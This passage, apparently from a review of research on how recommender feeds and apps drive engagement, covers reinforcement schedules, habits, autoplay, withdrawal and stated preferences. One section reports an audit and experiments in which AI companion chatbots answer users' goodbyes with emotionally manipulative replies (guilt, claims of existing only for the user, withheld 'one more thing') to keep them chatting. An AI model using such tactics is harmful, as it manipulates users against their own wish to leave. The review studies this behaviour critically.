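and another song is always worth 4 to her. A myopic recommender compares 2 with 4 and never plays the new song. A far-sighted one considers the whole sequence:

| Showing | Liking | Gain over the other song | Running total |
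|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 3.95 | −0.05 | −3.90 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 0.40 | −3.50 |
| 9 | 5.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 4.40 | 0.40 | 3.90 |
| 14 | 3.95 | −0.05 | 3.85 |

The first four showings lose 3.9 in total and the next nine gain 7.8, so 13 showings leave Alice 3.9 better off. Her liking peaks at the ninth showing, but stopping there would give up most of the benefit, so the feed should continue until the new song is worth less than the other one.

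A recommender that looks fewer than nine showings ahead would still never start. One that looks further ahead but discounts later showings would start only if its discount factor exceeded about 0.91 per showing.

The feed also has to predict which songs will grow on her. Suppose her liking for some songs follows the curve above, while her liking for the rest stays at 2. If the two kinds can be identified after the second showing, but not the first, and the feed immediately drops the songs that won't grow on her, it loses 4 on each of those and gains 3.9 on each of the others. The policy then produces a net gain only if more than half of the songs grow on her. With noisier feedback, that share would need to be higher.

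The effect in the example is also larger than the one Zajonc found. Alice's liking rises by 3.2 points in eight showings, whereas liking for Zajonc's stimuli rose by about one point in 25. With gains that small, repeating the new song could be worthwhile only if Alice initially liked it almost as much as the alternative.

Repeated exposure to a whole category may affect liking differently from repeated exposure to a single item. Almost all of this evidence concerns repeats of the same item, but Sguerra and colleagues note that people on short-video platforms mostly return to a creator or a type of content. Some experiments have found that exposure also raises liking for stimuli that participants hadn't seen before, but Szpunar and colleagues point out that these experiments used subliminal exposure.

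### Spacing the showings

In Berlyne's terms, the 0.8n in Alice's formula is the benefit of familiarity and the 0.05n² is boredom. After 13 showings, familiarity adds 10.4 and boredom subtracts 8.45, which leaves her liking at 3.95. If two weeks without the song remove a tenth of the boredom and none of the familiarity, her liking recovers to about 4.8, and the song is worth playing again. But if she also loses a tenth of the familiarity, her liking falls to about 3.8.

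More generally, suppose a rest removes a fraction b of the boredom and a fraction f of the familiarity. Her liking improves when 0.05n² × b is greater than 0.8n × f, which simplifies to

b/f > 16/n.

After two plays, a rest helps only if boredom fades more than eight times as fast as familiarity. After eight plays, boredom has to fade more than twice as fast, and after 13 only about 1.2 times as fast. The feed should therefore play the song at short intervals at first, while it is becoming familiar, and at longer intervals later.

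*Ex2Vec* leads to similar advice for a different reason. It doesn't model boredom separately, so a rest moves the listener back towards where she started. That undoes progress if she hasn't reached her peak interest, but helps if she has passed it.

Some Deezer listeners space out their plays of a song by themselves. Among those who replayed a song most, the time between plays stayed fairly stable and then gradually lengthened. This doesn't show that the longer gaps made the song more enjoyable, since growing boredom would also lead people to play it less often.

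The 2025 analysis has the same limitation. Listeners were especially likely to stay with a song if they replayed it immediately or about 24 hours later. The immediate replays probably come from people looping a song they love, and the daily ones may reflect routines such as a commute.

### When the platform and the user want the same schedule

The schedule that maximises engagement is also best for Alice if her welfare is her enjoyment at each showing, engagement measures that enjoyment accurately, she and the platform discount the future at the same rate, and both have the same alternative to the song. Under these conditions, 13 showings are best for both.

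If Alice's best alternative differs in value from the platform's, the platform may play the song too often. Suppose hers is a book worth 4 to her, while the platform's next-best song would produce only 3 units of engagement. As long as she stays, the platform gains by playing the new song 15 times, and the last two plays leave her 0.65 worse off in total.

Streaming services commonly count a play after 30 seconds, the industry's threshold for payments. The play counts the same whether Alice's liking for the song is 4.4 or 5.2, so this measure gives the platform no reason to stop recommending the song for a while so that she enjoys it more later, unless she would otherwise start skipping it.

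Each showing is worth only 2 to her by her original taste, so the best number of showings is zero, as with Nadia's chess stream.

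## Experiments on reward schedules, habits and endless feeds

A feed could keep Alice watching through reward as well as repeated exposure. Some clips delight her, many don't, and she can't tell which kind is coming next. Psychologists call the rule that links actions to rewards a *schedule of reinforcement*. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the main kinds in their 1957 book *Schedules of Reinforcement*, drawing largely on experiments with pigeons that pecked a disc for grain.

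| Schedule | When an action pays | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | Fast runs, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of actions | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | A pause, then faster as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | Slower but steady |

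Working faster brings more rewards on a ratio schedule but hardly helps on an interval schedule, where one action is enough once the time is up. Fixed schedules produce pauses after each reward because the next one is never close. On a variable-ratio schedule, the next peck might always bring a reward, so there is never a good time to stop.

Behaviour learned on a variable-ratio schedule is also slow to die out after the rewards end. One explanation is that the end is hard to detect. Suppose a gambler initially thinks a machine is equally likely to be working normally or to have stopped paying. If a working machine pays on every pull, a single failure shows that it has stopped. If a working machine pays on half of all pulls, the odds that it has stopped pass 20 to 1 after five failures in a row. If it pays on a tenth of pulls, the odds pass 20 to 1 after 29 failures in a row.

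Rare rewards make behaviour more persistent only in some respects. According to the theory of behavioural momentum, actions that have earned frequent rewards in a particular setting hold up better against some disruptions, such as a rival source of reward. A feed full of good clips could therefore be harder to interrupt than one with few.

### Prediction errors and likes

A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward she expected. In the simplest learning rule, she corrects her expectation by a fraction α of the error:

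new expectation = expectation + α × (reward − expectation)

If Alice expects 10 likes for a photo and gets 30, the error is 20. With α = 0.2, she expects 14 next time. This rule changes only what she expects, whereas Curmei and colleagues' conditioning equation uses a similar error to change a person's preferences.

When rewards are unpredictable, the errors never stop. Suppose one clip in ten is worth 1 to Alice and the rest are worth nothing. Her expectation settles near 0.1, and each good clip then produces an error of +0.9 and each dull one an error of −0.1. These errors cancel out on average, so under this rule unpredictability continues to surprise her without making the feed more attractive. The popular idea that unpredictability itself hooks people needs a further assumption, for instance that they learn more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments. If pleasant surprises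 counted double, Alice's expectation would settle at about 0.18, nearly twice the true average.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect how often people post. Their model balances two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. Suppose that leaving a gap of τ days between posts costs C/τ in effort and R × τ in missed rewards, where R is the average reward per day. The total is lowest when

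τ = √(C/R).

With C = 4, someone who earns 1 unit of reward a day should post every two days, and someone who earns 4 units should post daily.

Lindström and colleagues fitted their learning model to about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Gaps between Instagram posts were about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter.

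Past likes also improved predictions of when a person would post next, even after accounting for earlier gaps between posts. But that doesn't prove that the likes caused the posting. The analysis adjusted for the day of the week but not for the season, and a gardener, for example, may post more in spring, when her photographs also attract more likes.

In an experiment, 176 people could post memes as often as they liked for 25 minutes, and received likes that they believed came from other users. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, in an order that varied between participants. The gaps between posts were about 11% longer in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but the effect is modest, given that the average number of likes was more than three times as high in one half as in the other.

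### How far a feed resembles a slot machine

Swiping through clips fits the comparison quite well, because each swipe takes almost no effort, the next clip may be a good one, and swiping twice as fast gives Alice twice as many chances to find one.

Likes and messages don't fit a variable-ratio schedule well, because they arrive when other people send them. If six arrive in an hour, a user gets all six whether they check every five minutes or once at the end. This is closer to a variable-interval schedule, which should produce steady but slower checking.

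A slot machine also has fixed odds and takes money for every play. A recommender learns from Alice's responses, so the share of good clips can rise as she watches, and a dull clip takes only a few seconds of her time. Autoplay on a streaming service differs from both because it starts the next episode without any action from the viewer, so there is no response for a reward to strengthen.

The evidence on likes doesn't show that their unpredictability matters. Lindström and colleagues' model predicts shorter gaps between posts after higher rewards, on both ratio and interval schedules. Their experiment changed the average number of likes but kept the spread the same. To test the slot-machine explanation, an experimenter would have to keep the average the same and change the spread, for example by giving one group exactly 10 likes per post and another group anything from 0 to 20.

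### Habits that run without reward

A habit forms through rewards but can continue after they stop. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) defines habit as repeating past behaviour regardless of its value. Someone who posts purely from habit keeps posting at roughly her recent rate, however many likes she gets.

Turner and colleagues compared seven models on the Twitter posts of 2,696 people. They developed their analysis on 1,138 of them, registered it publicly, then repeated it on the other 1,558. Models that combined habit with reward learning fitted best, and also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. After a post that did better than expected, people tended to post again sooner, which habit alone can't explain. They found little evidence that people learn more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments.

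People who posted more often relied more on habit, although this relationship accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people. A steady pace isn't conclusive evidence of habit, because a busy month at work could also keep someone's posting low for weeks. Turner and colleagues assume in their model that the likes on a post don't depend on how long the person waited before posting, but concede that this is probably false. They found no relationship between their measures of habit or reward learning and people's well-being. They studied only posting and left scrolling to future work.

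The final experiment in Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, used different rewards to try to create habits. In it, 601 people decided whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, a second earned points for the opposite, and a third earned nothing. Everyone then judged 16 new headlines without rewards.

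| Training | Shared during training (true / false) | Shared after rewards stopped (true / false) |
|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 72% / 26% | 66% / 24% |
| No points | 45% / 19% | 40% / 24% |
| Points for misinformation | 48% / 43% | 54% / 33% |

The group trained on accuracy continued to distinguish true headlines from false ones much better than the other two groups. Ceylan and colleagues interpret this as habit, partly because all three groups gave similar ratings to the importance of accuracy and other sharing goals.

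But all three groups rated accuracy as very important, at about 6.5 out of 7. Accuracy training rewarded people for something they already wanted to do, so it may have taught them only to pay attention. Misinformation training is the better test, because it rewarded people for acting against their own goals. Its effect on their judgement disappeared when the points stopped. The gap between true and false sharing went from 5 percentage points back to 21, slightly more than in the group that had never earned points. People did remain more willing to share headlines of both kinds. The unrewarded test also came straight after the training, so it can't show how long any habit would last.

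Ceylan and colleagues' three earlier studies compared people who already differed in how habitually they shared news. In the first, the most habitual 15% accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared. *Report #12* from Transparent Replications, a project that re-examines psychology papers, notes that these studies had no checks for careless answers. Participants who clicked at random would have scored as more habitual than most and shared false headlines as readily as true ones. The reviewers found fewer problems in the training experiment. Ceylan and colleagues dispute much of the criticism and say they have since obtained similar results with attention checks.

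### Telling a habit from a liking

Suppose Alice opens a video app whenever she sits down on the bus. If this is a habit, sitting down is the cue, and moving the app's icon to another screen might break it. If she opens the app because she likes the videos, she will look for the icon and probably watch at home as well. If the videos get worse, her liking should fade once she notices, but the habit may continue for a while.

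The app's records look the same whether Alice opens it out of liking or habit, because they count how often she opens it. In terms of taste vectors, a liking raises her rating of a clip, while a habit raises the number of clips she sees without changing the rating. A recommender that treats every visit as evidence of taste will therefore overestimate how much a habitual user likes its clips. Liking and habit can also strengthen each other, since opening the app out of habit gives Alice more of the mere exposure that can increase liking.

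The distinction also affects which remedies are likely to help. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface may do more for habitual users than changing their rewards or appealing to their goals. Ceylan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that updates to Facebook's interface disrupted habitual posting.

### Switching off autoplay

Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users for *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* and found that the service's features encouraged people to watch more than they had planned. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how much more by randomly assigning 76 moderate to heavy users in the United States to keep autoplay on or switch it off for 10 to 17 days. Autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds, so viewers only have to press a button when it is off. A browser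 extension checked the setting, and participants obtained their viewing records from Netflix, including those for the previous six months.

Before the study, participants had watched Netflix for about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. That group's sessions also became about 18 minutes shorter relative to the other group's. The pause between episodes grew by about 24 seconds. The results don't show whether people came back sooner to make up for the shorter sessions.

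The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. To estimate how much viewing normally fluctuates, the researchers compared the study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length. But each of these overlapped almost completely with the next, and the six months they came from contain only about 16 separate periods of 11 days.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this kind of drop. But some participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep. Autoplay would keep adding minutes after a viewer fell asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may be time when nobody was watching.

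The drop in viewing also doesn't show that people felt better, since all four of the experiment's main outcomes were viewing times. Before it began, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Yet 62% disagreed with statements in favour of letting programmes play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Participants were also divided over whether its drawbacks outweighed its convenience. These answers are some evidence that the default didn't match what many participants wanted, but they don't show that the extra viewing harmed them.

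Endless feeds of short videos have no end credits to prompt a pause, so an app has to create one. *SelfStop*, an app built for *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), interrupts people watching YouTube Shorts with cues about themselves. The laboratory experiment divided 84 participants into four groups of 21 and let them watch for up to 30 minutes. It recorded both how many videos they watched and how satisfied they were, so that researchers could distinguish less use from better use. A single session can't show whether people watch more later or learn to ignore the interruption.

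Friction before an app opens works at an earlier point. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model it should achieve little, because the reflective self already decides whether to visit. It should help more if people often open the app from habit, which the model leaves out. Delivering notifications in batches changes the reward schedule. If messages arrive only at noon and six, checking at three never turns up a new one, so people should eventually stop checking between deliveries. A strong habit would delay that, and a person waiting for an urgent message might worry more. Less checking alone therefore wouldn't show that either measure had made people happier.

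### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Loot boxes are much closer to slot machines than feeds are. They are video game items with random contents that players can buy with real money. If one box in 50 holds the item a player wants, she faces a variable-ratio schedule and pays for each attempt.

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers. Those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. The effect size, η², was 0.054, so one measure accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23 if the relationship is roughly linear. For other in-game purchases, η² was only 0.004, or a correlation of about 0.06, which suggests that the random contents of loot boxes matter.

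The participants in that survey had chosen to take part in a study of loot boxes and knew its aims. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed another 1,172 gamers who did not know the study was about loot boxes. The link was almost identical, at 0.051. The first result is therefore unlikely to be due to who volunteered or what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but the second survey does not show what causes the link.

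Buying loot boxes might lead people into problem gambling, or people who already have gambling problems might find loot boxes especially attractive. Problem gamblers might also overspend on everything in a game. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* tested this last explanation using the removal of loot boxes from the online game *Heroes of the Storm*. Problem gamblers spent significantly less in the game afterwards, which wouldn't be expected if they overspent on everything. But in some analyses, this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Other changes to the game could also have affected spending.

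Even a reliable fall in spending wouldn't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems, because under both remaining explanations problem gamblers would spend less once the boxes were removed. A better test would follow players who have no gambling problems when they start buying loot boxes, and compare them with similar players who don't buy any.

The effect on welfare is also unclear. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022) surveyed 2,728 people who had played games with loot boxes in the past month, and summarised their findings in the paper's title, *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*. An average over all players could hide serious harm to a few heavy spenders. Even if loot boxes mostly attract people who already have a gambling problem, a game that maximises revenue will still earn a disproportionate share of its revenue from purchases those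 people may struggle to control.

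## Use that relieves withdrawal or fear of missing out

People can also keep using something because stopping feels bad. Alice might enjoy her feed less than she used to but still go back to it because she gets restless without it or fears missing what her friends are doing there. Her use can rise as her enjoyment falls, and a recommender that measures only use could not distinguish this from growing enthusiasm.

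### Opponent-process theory

In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed that the brain automatically counteracts strong feelings. A stimulus sets off a first response, the *a-process*, which triggers a slower response with the opposite feeling, the *b-process*. The person's feeling is the difference between the two. When the stimulus ends, the a-process stops at once but the b-process lingers, so the person feels discomfort after pleasure or relief after fear.

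Repetition hardly changes the a-process, but it makes the b-process start sooner, grow stronger and last longer. A repeated pleasure therefore becomes less enjoyable and has a worse aftermath.

Some of their best evidence comes from dogs that received electric shocks. In the first sessions, a dog's heart rate could rise by 150 beats a minute during a shock. Afterwards it often fell to 20 or 30 beats below normal and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shocks hardly raised the heart rate, but it then fell further, sometimes by more than 50 beats, and took two to five minutes to recover. When released after early sessions, the dogs crept around the room, but after later ones they ran about and jumped up at people.

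Ducklings showed the same pattern with a pleasant stimulus. They cried when experimenters took away a moving object they had been watching, and cried more each time it happened. They also learned to push a pole to bring the object back.

The other examples are looser. Opiate users lose the initial rush while their withdrawal gets worse, and parachutists feel stunned after their first jumps but elated once they are experienced. Solomon and Corbit rely on "public lore" for their claim that couples go from ecstasy to contentment but suffer intensely when they part. They also concede that they can't predict which pleasures have a strong b-process. Marijuana and some aesthetic pleasures may have none, so we can't assume that a video feed has one.

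How long the aftereffect lasts also matters. A dog that got a single M&M ate it, stared tensely at the experimenter's hand, and lost interest after 15 to 30 seconds. Solomon and Corbit compare this to people who can't stop eating peanuts unless something interrupts them for longer than the craving lasts. They don't expect such brief cravings to produce lasting addiction, because the discomfort goes away without another dose. A feed that starts the next clip immediately could keep Alice watching in the same way, and a short pause might be enough for her to stop.

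### A worked example

A small model shows when a lasting aftereffect would increase engagement. The numbers are invented.

In each period, Alice either uses a video app or doesn't. Using it gives her a pleasure of 1 and adds 0.25 to an unpleasant aftereffect, b, which fades by 20% per period. If she uses the app every time, b rises until the amount that fades equals the amount she adds, which happens at 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. Using the app also relieves 40% of whatever aftereffect she has at the time, so

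feeling while using = 1 − 0.6b

feeling while not using = −b

gap = 1 + 0.4b.

| Earlier uses | Aftereffect | Using | Not using | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | −0.61 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.33 | −1.12 | 1.45 |
| Very many | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.50 |

Her enjoyment falls by three quarters, but the gap grows by half, because not using the app gets worse faster than using it does.

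A wider gap raises engagement only if something else competes for Alice's time. Suppose the value of her best alternative is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and she picks whichever option will feel better right now. At first she uses the app half the time, and her average welfare, measured by how she feels, is 1.25 per period. As the aftereffect builds up, her use rises by a third and settles at two thirds of the time, while her welfare falls to about 0.61, below the 1 she would have averaged from the alternatives if the app had never existed.

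This result depends on the app relieving the aftereffect. If it didn't, she would feel 1 − b while using the app and −b otherwise, so the gap would be 1 whatever the value of b. She would still suffer from the aftereffect, but a platform would gain nothing by making it worse.

The relief must also be specific to the app. If phoning a friend also relieved 40% of the aftereffect, both activities would become more attractive by the same amount, and the gap between them would not change. Solomon and Corbit make a similar assumption about drugs, that the quickest way to end a craving is to take the substance that caused it. They say they don't know why this is so. It is a bigger assumption for an app, since many other activities can relieve restlessness.

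### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that a person can come to want something more without liking it more and without suffering when it is absent. They use *wanting* to mean a motivational pull, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of a syringe, and *liking* to mean the pleasure of the reward itself. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence.

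Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without any sign that they enjoyed it more. In an experiment with cocaine users, one button gave a very low dose of cocaine and another gave salt water. The users said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

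According to this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people oversensitive to drug cues, and this can last for years. Robinson and Berridge agree that many addicted people take drugs to avoid withdrawal. But they doubt that avoiding withdrawal is the main problem, because cocaine causes only weak withdrawal and people often relapse months after detoxification, when they are no longer in distress.

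The two theories can predict the same usage but very different welfare. Suppose Alice has no aftereffect, but cues such as notifications add a third of a point to the app's pull without adding to her enjoyment. She again uses it two thirds of the time, because she picks it whenever the alternative is worth less than 1.33. Her average welfare is about 1.22, twice as high as with the aftereffect, and she loses only when the app displaces something slightly better.

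A break would help distinguish the two cases. If Alice's discomfort is an aftereffect of use, she should feel bad at first and then recover. If cues trigger it, she should feel fine until she sees a notification, and turning notifications off may help her more than a week's break.

### What happens when people stop

Evidence that abstaining from social media causes withdrawal is mixed. Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, asked 51 students to stay off social networks for a week. The students answered phone prompts about their mood and cravings three times a day before, during and after the break.

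Wadsley and Ihssen expected more craving, more negative feelings and fewer positive ones. Craving didn't rise. Negative feelings and boredom decreased somewhat, but so did positive feelings. Laboratory tests showed no change in how much effort the students would make to access social media or how strongly they were drawn to images of it. Students with more signs of problematic use didn't react differently.

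This is evidence against a strong withdrawal syndrome, but the study could easily have missed a weak one. Only 35 participants answered enough prompts for the mood analysis, and all had volunteered to give up social media. They could also keep using messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which may have relieved any discomfort.

The earlier studies that Wadsley and Ihssen review disagree with each other:

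- Stieger and Lewetz found more craving and boredom during a week off, and about 60% of participants lapsed at least once.
- Sheldon and colleagues found that people felt less connected after 48 hours without Facebook, and those who felt most disconnected used it more later.
- Turel and colleagues found that stress fell during abstinence, and fell most among problematic users, who should have had the worst withdrawal.
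- Another experiment tested breaks of one to four weeks and found no effect on daily well-being or loneliness.

Lapses are weak evidence of withdrawal, because someone can open an app from habit or because a friend sends a link. Boredom is weak evidence too, since giving up any pastime leaves time to fill. Wadsley and Ihssen therefore say that symptoms should last for at least several hours or days before researchers call them withdrawal.

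A week should be long enough to detect withdrawal if it resembles withdrawal from drugs. According to *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms*, most substance withdrawal begins and peaks within seven days. In the worked example, about four fifths of the aftereffect disappears over seven periods without use. A week-long study would cover most of this recovery if a period is a day, but if a period is a minute, questions asked three times a day would miss nearly all of the recovery.

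### Fear of missing out

People can also feel uncomfortable during a break from an app because of what others are doing. In 2013, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues defined *fear of missing out* as a pervasive worry that others may be having rewarding experiences without you. In their questionnaire, people rate how true ten statements are of them on a scale from 1 to 5. One statement is about being bothered by missing a chance to meet friends. The questionnaire measures a general tendency, so a high score among heavy users wouldn't show that an app had caused the fear.

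Unlike a b-process, the fear of missing out doesn't require earlier use. A student who has never had Instagram can worry about a party her friends are arranging on it. Waiting may not ease her worry, because the reason for it remains as long as her friends keep using the app.

Losing all contact may cause the most distress. *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness* describes a study in which students went without any media, including messaging, for 24 hours. Distress was the most common experience, and the students reported isolation and a strong fear of missing out. By contrast, Wadsley and Ihssen cite evidence that a week without social media reduced this fear.

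Fear of missing out can make a platform seem to benefit people it harms when its value is measured, as is common, by how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Suppose TikTok takes up Alice's evenings and leaves her $1 worse off than if it didn't exist. If she were the only one of her friends without it, she would be $5 worse off than if it didn't exist. She would therefore need at least $4 to leave alone, and the usual measure would count that $4 as her benefit from TikTok, even though she would pay up to $1 for everyone to leave.

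In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in experiments that gave college students real incentives. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram made users better off. When the researchers counted the harm a platform does to people who don't use it, the estimated effect was negative. They also found that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

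This is strong evidence that using a platform doesn't by itself show that people are glad it exists, at least among students, whose friends are likely to be on the same apps. It doesn't directly measure fear of missing out, since a student might also want TikTok gone because she thinks it is bad for her friends.

When use relieves withdrawal, the payment someone would need to skip it can also overstate how much they benefit from it. In the worked example, once the aftereffect has settled at 1.25, Alice would want at least 1.5 to skip a period with nothing else to do, but using the app gives her only 0.25. She could eventually solve this problem by leaving on her own, but in the TikTok case her friends would have to leave too.

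### Messages that delay a goodbye

A chatbot can influence a user as she tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined apps that offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

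In an audit of chatbot apps, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to users' goodbyes were classed as emotionally manipulative, compared with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a well-being app, had none. The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would give 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The audit can't show whether the companies intended this, since a language model could also have learned clingy farewells from fiction.

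De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate survey, 1,137 people saw one of the replies and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
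|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Promising users one more thing worked best and didn't significantly increase their intention to quit. A company that tracked both time spent and how many users quit would have reason to keep doing it. However, the survey asked about a fictional app, and nobody observed whether people actually quit.

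De Freitas and colleagues call this tactic "fear of missing out", but it has little to do with what Przybylski's questionnaire measures. The tactic works by withholding information that people stay to hear. Curiosity explained part of the effect, while enjoyment and guilt explained none. Several of the other tactics provoked anger, which led people to write more messages but not stay longer. Among the participants who kept writing and whose messages the researchers read, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

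A second experiment found the effect equally strong after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it doesn't require a long relationship and is poor evidence of dependence. Politeness may also explain part of it, since a reply that mentions something more invites an answer in a way that a plain goodbye doesn't.

### Liking and attachment over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people long enough to see whether wanting and liking diverge. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They made these versions with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour. Participants talked to their version for five to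 ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown slightly tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Over the month, this sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. People who had used the warmer versions also became more interested in future AI companionship. Yet a month with a warm version did not detectably improve emotional or social health compared with a cold one.

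This resembles the worked example, but the changes are much smaller than those in the table. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of the rise may be the normal sadness of an ending. To show withdrawal, researchers would need to find that people still felt worse days after losing the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by their individual trends, and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show this pattern, because wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. For most participants, wanting and liking rose or fell together.

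The comparison between versions is more informative because participants didn't choose which one they got. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both rising wanting and falling liking. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was about one more for every 11.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that. Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences after a single conversation, when warmth has its greatest appeal. Training on return visits instead might not correct this, because attachment could keep people coming back after the appeal has faded.

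## Tests of whether engagement reflects endorsed choices

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Inversion Problem* that recommenders predict clicks, while their designers hope to identify preferences. Researchers test how far the two differ by comparing what people click or watch with what they say they wanted.

Suppose Alice watches most match highlights to the end and skips half the cookery videos in her feed, but says the next morning that she would like less football and more cookery. Her answer could be a passing mood, so researchers look for a pattern across many people and items. They can also ask at different times, since Alice may want one thing when she plans her week and another just after a clip ends. In some experiments, researchers instead give some people more time to choose, on the assumption that unhurried choices are closer to what people would endorse.

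### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

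Overall, readers rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. Readers rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets, so the algorithm's choice would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. Its political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37).

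From 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a mostly chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, according to a paper cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm therefore greatly increases use while hardly increasing the share of tweets that people say they want. Both can be true, because a slightly better feed might keep many people who were about to leave. But the extra use doesn't measure how much more people liked the tweets.

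Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's feed. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking those opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed that people endorse could therefore be more one-sided than one that maximises engagement.

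Nobody used the simulated feed, so it can't show whether people would have been happier with it or come back less often. The engagement algorithm had also picked about half of the available tweets. A platform could choose from a much larger pool, which might include civil tweets from opponents that people would be glad to read.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 6,488 participants to receive recommendations based on either their actual preferences or the preferences they would ideally like to have. The ideal-preference group clicked somewhat less, but felt better off, thought their time was better spent and said they would pay more for the service. This suggests a company might make up for some of the lost clicks in other ways, though stated willingness to pay is a weaker guide to revenue than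 actual subscriptions.

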